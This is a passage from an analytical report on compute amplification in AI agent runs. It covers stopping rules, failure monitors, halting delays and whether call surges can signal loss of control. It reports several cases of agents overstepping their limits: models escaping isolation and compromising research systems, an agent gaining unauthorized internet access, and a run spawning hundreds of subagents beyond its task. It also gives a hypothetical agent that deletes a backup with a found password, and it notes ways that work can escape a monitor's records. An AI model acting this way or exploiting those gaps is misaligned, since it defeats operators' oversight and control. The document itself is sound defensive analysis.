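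With GPT-5.5 and an allowance of 1,200 calls, the controller scored 71.5 per cent, the simpler agent 63.7 and Codex 58.0. The simpler agent used about 18 per cent of its allowance, or some 216 calls, and its score stayed near 64 per cent whether it was allowed 400 calls or 1,200. Across three models, the controller used between 89 and 101 per cent of its allowance. With GPT-5.5, it therefore made about five times as many calls as the simpler agent and scored 7.8 percentage points higher.

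The extra deliberation did not help on small budgets. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 400 calls, the controller scored 56.6 per cent and the simpler agent 62.7. At 1,200 calls, the controller led by 67.2 to 65.3. There is no way to tell from the study how much the budget messages helped, because every system received them. Even with the messages, the controller could slightly exceed its budget, because the software checked the total only between rounds and let workers already under way finish.

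Models are also slow to detect that a run is failing. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed runs to five models and prompted them at each turn to estimate how much more budget the task would need, or to label it impossible. In runs that eventually failed, the models still labelled the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after 60 per cent of the budget had been used. Stopping whenever a model labelled the task impossible would still have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These results support stopping a run when the model judges the task impossible, but not extending the budget because the model judges it feasible.

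*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In most of them, the record already contained enough evidence to justify stopping, but no agent used it. Agents detected a problem in about a third of the runs but never managed to undo it. An outside monitor could read the same evidence without relying on the agent's optimistic assessment of the run.

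### Halting a good run or continuing a bad one

Money already spent should not affect the decision to stop. Let s be the chance that a run will succeed if it continues, V the value of success, R the remaining cost and H the extra cost of cleaning up after a halt. Continuing is worth sV − R on average and halting is worth −H, so halting is better when

s < (R − H) / V.

If success is worth $50, finishing costs $2 and cleaning up costs 50 cents, the operator should halt the run only when the chance of success is below 3 per cent. If success is worth $3, the threshold is 50 per cent. R, the cost of finishing, is hard to estimate for a runaway run, but the run budget sets a maximum. If the agent can do damage, R should also include the expected damage.

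The study by Wang and colleagues gives a rough idea of when early halting is worthwhile. They trained a small model to monitor coding agents and tuned it to stop about 5 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded. Across four models, this saved 14.6 to 20.4 per cent of all tokens. The largest saving was with Qwen3.6-27B, where, out of 500 runs, the monitor halted 51 that would have failed and 16 that would have succeeded. It therefore saved 20.4 per cent of the tokens but lost 3.2 successes per 100 runs. If cost is proportional to tokens, halting these runs is worthwhile only when a success is worth less than about 6.4 times the cost of an average run. Few people would pay $1 to attempt a software repair worth only $6, so for most such work this monitor would halt too many runs that would have succeeded.

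Restarting a stopped run can raise the success rate, but it uses more tokens. With a more sensitive alarm that stopped about a quarter of the good runs, giving the new run access to the old one's edits raised the success rate from 66.6 to 71.8 per cent and used 43.8 per cent more tokens. Each additional success therefore took as many tokens as about 8.4 average runs. Restarting from nothing raised the rate only to 66.8 per cent and used 18.2 per cent more tokens. For valuable tasks, the best use of a failure alarm may be to trigger a second attempt, despite the extra tokens.

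Repeated checks add to the risk of stopping a good run, because the run has to pass all of them. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Doomed from the Start* that two checks that each pass 98 per cent of good runs may together pass only 96 per cent. Their method sets one limit on mistaken halts for the whole run and divides it among the checks. In the best case it cut tokens by 60.2 per cent while letting about 90 per cent of good runs finish. The agents were small models playing a crafting game and shopping online. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, which customers of closed models can't see.

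Steering carries risks of its own, even though TokenOps treats it as the gentler option. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, used a model to predict failure and then either undid the agent's last action or warned it. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails when left alone, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils. The success rate changes by pr − (1 − p)d, so intervention helps only if

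p > d / (r + d).

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, intervention rescued about 12 per cent of failures and spoiled about 56 per cent of successes, which puts the threshold failure rate at 82 per cent. The agent's failure rate was higher, at 89 per cent, and in the full test the warnings raised its success rate by 2.8 points. On a set of factual questions, similar interventions cut another model's success rate from 64 per cent to about 38 per cent, although the predictor was highly accurate overall. An operator can measure r and d on about 50 tasks before switching such a system on. TokenOps intervenes differently, but moving a working agent to a cheaper model or cutting its prompt could plausibly disrupt it too.

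Pausing a run by mistake does less harm than ending it, provided the system keeps the agent's files and conversation. The provider may still discard the run's cached computation during the pause, and someone has to check the run. At the rate of requests in Zhu and colleagues' study, an alarm that wrongly paused 5 per cent of them would have gone off six or seven times a day across all the developers. They could probably handle that during working hours, but an agent paused by mistake at midnight would stay paused until morning.

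## What amplification can reveal about loss of control

So far, the reason for stopping a run has been to save money. A surge in calls might also be an early sign of loss of control, meaning unauthorised behaviour that operators can't promptly notice or stop. If it were reliable, operators would have a reason to measure amplification even when they could easily afford the calls.

### Expense, overreach and loss of control

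An expensive run can be what its operator wanted. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a $2,600 run of one task in the MirrorCode benchmark, in which the AI worked for 19 days without human intervention. Only about 1 per cent of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded cost more than $178, so this run was extreme, but the AI was doing its assigned task and nothing suggests that anyone lost control of it. Cost can also vary for the same work. Peter Steinberger's $1.3 million month of Codex use would have cost about $300,000 without a setting called Fast Mode, according to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*.

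A run can also exceed its task cheaply and in plain view. For example, an agent asked to correct one spelling mistake might rewrite the whole paragraph. The extra work costs a few cents, and the user can see and undo it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. OpenAI noticed and paused access, which shows that the model's operators could still stop it.

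Loss of control can also take little compute, even when the agent keeps to its task. For example, an agent told to free some disk space might find an administrator's password and use it to delete the company's only backup. It has freed the space in two or three calls, but nobody authorised that access, and nobody notices until they need the backup.

Real cases often combine these problems. The Codex run with 826 subagents was reportedly both expensive and far outside its task. Compute measures directly detect only the expense, so they can serve as a warning of loss of control only if loss of control usually comes with unusual compute use.

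### The argument in four premises

The case for using amplification as a warning sign rests on four premises:

1. Loss of control takes sustained compute.
2. That compute appears in the call tree.
3. It looks different from work that someone approved.
4. Operators can act on the warning in time.

An alarm helps only when all four premises hold. If each held in 80 per cent of cases, independently of the others, the alarm would give a useful warning in 41 per cent of cases (0.8⁴). The argument therefore works only if each premise is true most of the time.

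### How much compute loss of control takes

The deleted backup is a counterexample to the first premise, since a single call can do serious harm. Counting calls could not have helped anyone foresee the damage, because the run was still tiny when the backup was deleted.

One reply is that a single call does this much harm only if the agent already has the access it needs. An agent without that access usually needs many attempts to find it. Long runs also give more opportunities for something to go wrong, as OpenAI points out about persistent models. If each action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing a serious boundary, the chance of crossing at least one is about 1 per cent in a run of 100 actions and about 63 per cent in a run of 10,000.

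Sustained compute use is a plausible sign of loss of control that an agent has to work towards, or that continues for hours or days, but it does not indicate a single harmful action. Restricted permissions and human approval protect better against such actions because they apply before the action takes effect.

### Compute outside the call tree

Some compute is missing from the operator's records. One developer's Codex log contained none of the 1,917 requests that the agent's own programs had made through a separate account. Large companies' records have gaps too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how much the company's researchers use coding agents, but the figures cover "most, but not all, usage" because the researchers' tools change quickly.

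A company that runs its own models can reduce this problem by counting tokens at the servers, where an agent can't avoid the count by calling the model from a different program. The company can compare the servers' total with the total from known runs. If the servers process 10 billion tokens in a day and known runs account for 9.7 billion, 300 million remain unexplained. But if the unexplained amount normally varies between 250 million and 350 million, an unauthorised run of 40 million tokens could easily go unnoticed. The comparison also misses any work an agent does with another company's model or on another company's machines.

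Even complete records can hide a pattern if the work is spread over many runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during internal security tests and compromised parts of the research systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI gives no totals for tokens, cost or agents, so the account contains no compute figure that would have flagged the incident. It says only that the agents mainly responsible used "an incredibly large amount of reasoning effort". These agents also pooled computing power across separate tests, so no single call tree contained all their work.

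A count across all the tests might have risen early, but outsiders can't check this without the numbers and a normal range. Heavy agent traffic caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI responded to the outage without understanding what the agents were doing, which it discovered only after an alert about unusual use of credentials on 19 July. The outage is a reason to investigate surges in load, though operators can notice a surge and still miss its cause.

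### Large runs that someone approved

The third premise is the hardest to defend, because approved runs can be enormous. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics about how fluids flow. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of nonstop work for one agent. An alarm based on the number of agents would rank this run as far more suspicious than the one that started 826 subagents to check an interface.

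OpenAI treats such runs as a reason for caution. According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's November document *Managing frontier AI risk* cites the 10,000 agents to explain why research needs tight controls, since research sometimes uses larger groups of agents than its public products do. Research also involves models that have not finished their safety training, and training runs include huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

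Everyday use is growing as well. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of tokens a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that these researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled roughly every month. If an operator's normal costs grew that fast, the median would reach an alarm threshold set at three times its starting value in about seven weeks.

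Spending can't keep doubling every month for long. A year of that would multiply it by 4,096, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year. The spending figures also don't show whether each run is getting larger, because researchers may just be starting more runs. But while normal use is rising quickly, an operator has to keep raising the alarm threshold, and unauthorised use that grows at a similar pace could be mistaken for normal use.

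It is better to compare a run with its own approved limits, because they stay valid when other people's runs get larger. Before a run starts, someone could state how many agents it may use, for how long and at what cost. An approval for 10,000 agents over 100 hours would cover the Navier–Stokes run. If the interface check had been approved for 20 agents, it would have been flagged when it started its twenty-first.

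The premise fails when unauthorised work stays within the approved limits. If 50 of 10,000 approved agents abandon their task and do something else, they account for 0.5 per cent of the run, and its total may not change. The premise is therefore most plausible for small jobs that become large and least plausible for the largest runs, where agents have the most compute available to misuse.

### Ten true cases in a million runs

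If loss of control is rare, most alarms will be false even when the alarm is accurate. Suppose 10 runs in a million involve loss of control, and the alarm detects 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. In a million runs, it would correctly flag about 9 and wrongly flag about 1,000.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Normal run | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

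Only about 1 alarm in 112 is real. At half an hour each, checking all 1,009 alarms would take one person about 500 hours, or roughly three months of work. For half the alarms to be real, the share of normal runs wrongly flagged would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 9 in a million. An alarm based on compute alone is unlikely to be that precise, because normal runs vary so much in how much compute they use.

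The alarm could still help to choose runs for a closer check, because it raises the probability of loss of control from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 112, which is almost 900 times as high. If the closer check detects 90 per cent of the real cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, people have to review about 8 real cases and 10 false ones. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Two alarms that both count tokens would tend to flag the same large, legitimate runs, so the closer check should examine what the agents did.

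OpenAI already monitors its models in stages, but starts from their behaviour instead of their compute use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The whole system uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the models it monitors. Counting calls uses almost none, so an operator who can't monitor everything could examine the runs with unusual amplification first. Small runs, including those that do harm in one call, would then get less attention.

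Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, gives real alert rates from an earlier OpenAI system. In the five months to March 2026, the system analysed tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did on a task). None triggered the highest level of alert. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert that a person had to review, and many of those came from deliberate tests. That is at most 1 alert per 10,000 trajectories, a tenth of the false-alarm rate in the example. These figures don't show how many problems the system missed, and OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered every run that used tools.

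Because real cases are rare, it is also hard to show that an alarm detects 90 per cent of them. If an operator knew of ten cases and the alarm had detected nine, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 55 per cent to almost 100 per cent. The calculation would also leave out any cases that nobody discovered. Operators can stage more cases as tests, but an agent in a staged case may use compute differently from one that is actually out of control.

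### Growth before a halt

The fourth premise depends on how quickly the problem grows and how long people take to respond. If the number of agents doubles every d minutes, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power t/d during a delay of t minutes. With a doubling time of five minutes, the number grows by 8 per cent during a delay of 35 seconds. In an hour it doubles twelve times, so one agent becomes 4,096.

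OpenAI can now halt its research models within the shorter of those times. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that covers every research workload that generates model output. The system stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if Control Room goes down. The halt takes effect where the models run, so researchers don't need to build a stop function into each program. 日本時事新聞 attributes the 35 seconds to cached permission checks and reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

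Detecting a problem and deciding what to do usually take much longer than the halt itself. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent gained limited, unauthorized internet access. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job for another two and a half hours. Nothing suggests that this agent was multiplying. If the number of agents had been doubling every five minutes, it would have grown twelvefold in the first 18 minutes. The remaining time would have allowed another thirty doublings, which is growth by a further factor of about a billion, although the hardware would have run out long before then.

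OpenAI's targets would still allow rapid growth. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Together, the two periods can last an hour, which is long enough for the 4,096-fold increase. The 35-second halt adds only another 8 per cent, so shortening it further would make little difference unless OpenAI also detects problems and makes decisions faster.

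Operators can gain time by limiting in advance how many agents can run at once. If the limit is 20 and each agent takes ten minutes, 120 agents can run during an hour's delay instead of thousands. The total then grows steadily instead of exponentially, which gives people a reasonable chance of responding in time. But neither limiting nor halting the agents can recall a sent email or restore a deleted file. Programs that an agent has already started may also keep running after the model's output is stopped.

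An automatic halt would avoid the hour of human delay, but with the alarm in the example it would stop about 111 normal runs for every real case. If each mistaken pause costs $20, automatic pausing is worthwhile when catching a real case prevents more than about $2,200 in damage. A mistaken pause would cost more in a very large run. Pausing the Navier–Stokes run by mistake would have left 10,000 agents idle, so its operators would have needed much better evidence before accepting an automatic halt.

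### Counting authority instead of compute

An agent might start 500 subagents that can only read files, or one that can delete a live database. Call amplification will usually be much higher in the first case, but the second is more dangerous. Molly Wang's authority reproduction number (R) therefore counts only the subagents that receive authority to take irreversible actions, averaged over the agents that already have that authority.

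If each authorised agent starts c subagents on average, and each subagent has probability s of receiving authority, then each authorised agent produces an average of R = cs authorised subagents. For example, an agent that starts three subagents and authorises a quarter of them on average has R = 0.75. Because R is below 1, authority tends to die out as delegation continues, even though the run may keep growing. The run still needs a budget, because agents without authority can use unlimited compute.

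Wang uses the same branching mathematics as the model of recursive spawning to calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe anywhere in a run. Each authorised agent causes one with probability p, independently of the others. Let h be the probability that the run causes none. For that to happen, the root must cause none, and neither may any authorised branch below it. If the number of authorised subagents follows a Poisson distribution, this gives

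h = (1 − p)e^(−R(1 − h)),

and the total risk is 1 − h. The table gives the solutions for two values of p.

| Authority reproduction number R | Total risk if p = 0.001 | Total risk if p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0020 | 0.000020 |
| 1 | 0.044 | 0.0045 |
| 1.5 | 0.584 | 0.583 |

When R is below 1, the run contains 1/(1 − R) authorised agents on average, so the total risk is close to p/(1 − R). Making each agent a hundred times safer therefore reduces the total risk a hundredfold. When R is exactly 1, the total risk is roughly the square root of 2p, which gives 0.045 for p = 0.001, close to the exact answer. Making each agent a hundred times safer then reduces the total risk only tenfold.

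When R is above 1, making each agent safer does little to reduce the total risk of catastrophe. With R = 1.5, authority has a 58 per cent chance of spreading forever. In a run that never ends, even a tiny risk per agent, p, eventually leads to a catastrophe. The total risk is therefore at least 58 per cent unless p is exactly zero.

This result is theoretical, and Wang tested it only with calculations and synthetic data, which do not estimate the safety of real agents. The floor on risk also depends on runs that can continue forever, so a depth limit removes it. With a limit of three levels below the root, a run with R = 1.5 has an average of 1 + 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375, or about 8.1, authorised agents. If p is 0.001, the total risk is at most 0.8 per cent instead of 58 per cent, though even 0.8 per cent may be far too high for a catastrophe.

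Shared faults set a different lower limit on the total risk, so a low R is not enough to make a run safe. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that all the agents have the same defect and that it causes a catastrophe. With R = 0.5 and p = 0.001, the total risk rises from 0.2 per cent to about 1.2 per cent, and reducing p cannot bring it below 1 per cent.

Wang also proposes a risk budget, which works much like a run's budget for money. The run starts with a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, say 5 per cent. Before approving an irreversible action, the system deducts an upper limit on that action's risk, and it refuses any action whose limit exceeds what remains. The deductions total at most 5 per cent, so the chance of any catastrophe is also at most 5 per cent, even if the agents' failures are related.

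Agents that only explore in isolation use none of this budget. In a simulation of 200,000 episodes, the system had to choose the best of several candidate solutions and act on it. When every candidate counted as 1 per cent of risk, the system could compare only 5. When only the chosen candidate counted, the best number to compare was 14, and the average value of the result, after a deduction for the search, rose by 5.75 per cent.

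The guarantee depends on the risk estimates, which can be wrong because of how agents choose their actions. Suppose half of all proposed actions carry no risk and half carry a 2 per cent risk. An estimate of 1 per cent per action is right on average, and a 5 per cent budget seems to allow five actions. But if an agent mostly requests authority for the difficult cases, all five could carry a 2 per cent risk, for a total of almost 10 per cent. The estimate has to account for why the agent chose the action, and Wang does not show how to produce such an estimate.

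To measure R, an operator needs the call tree and a record of every grant of authority. The record would show when delegation was spreading dangerous permissions, even in a run that used little compute. But it would not include access that agents obtained without permission, such as the administrator's password in the backup example, so a system that was out of control in this way could have a recorded authority reproduction number of zero.
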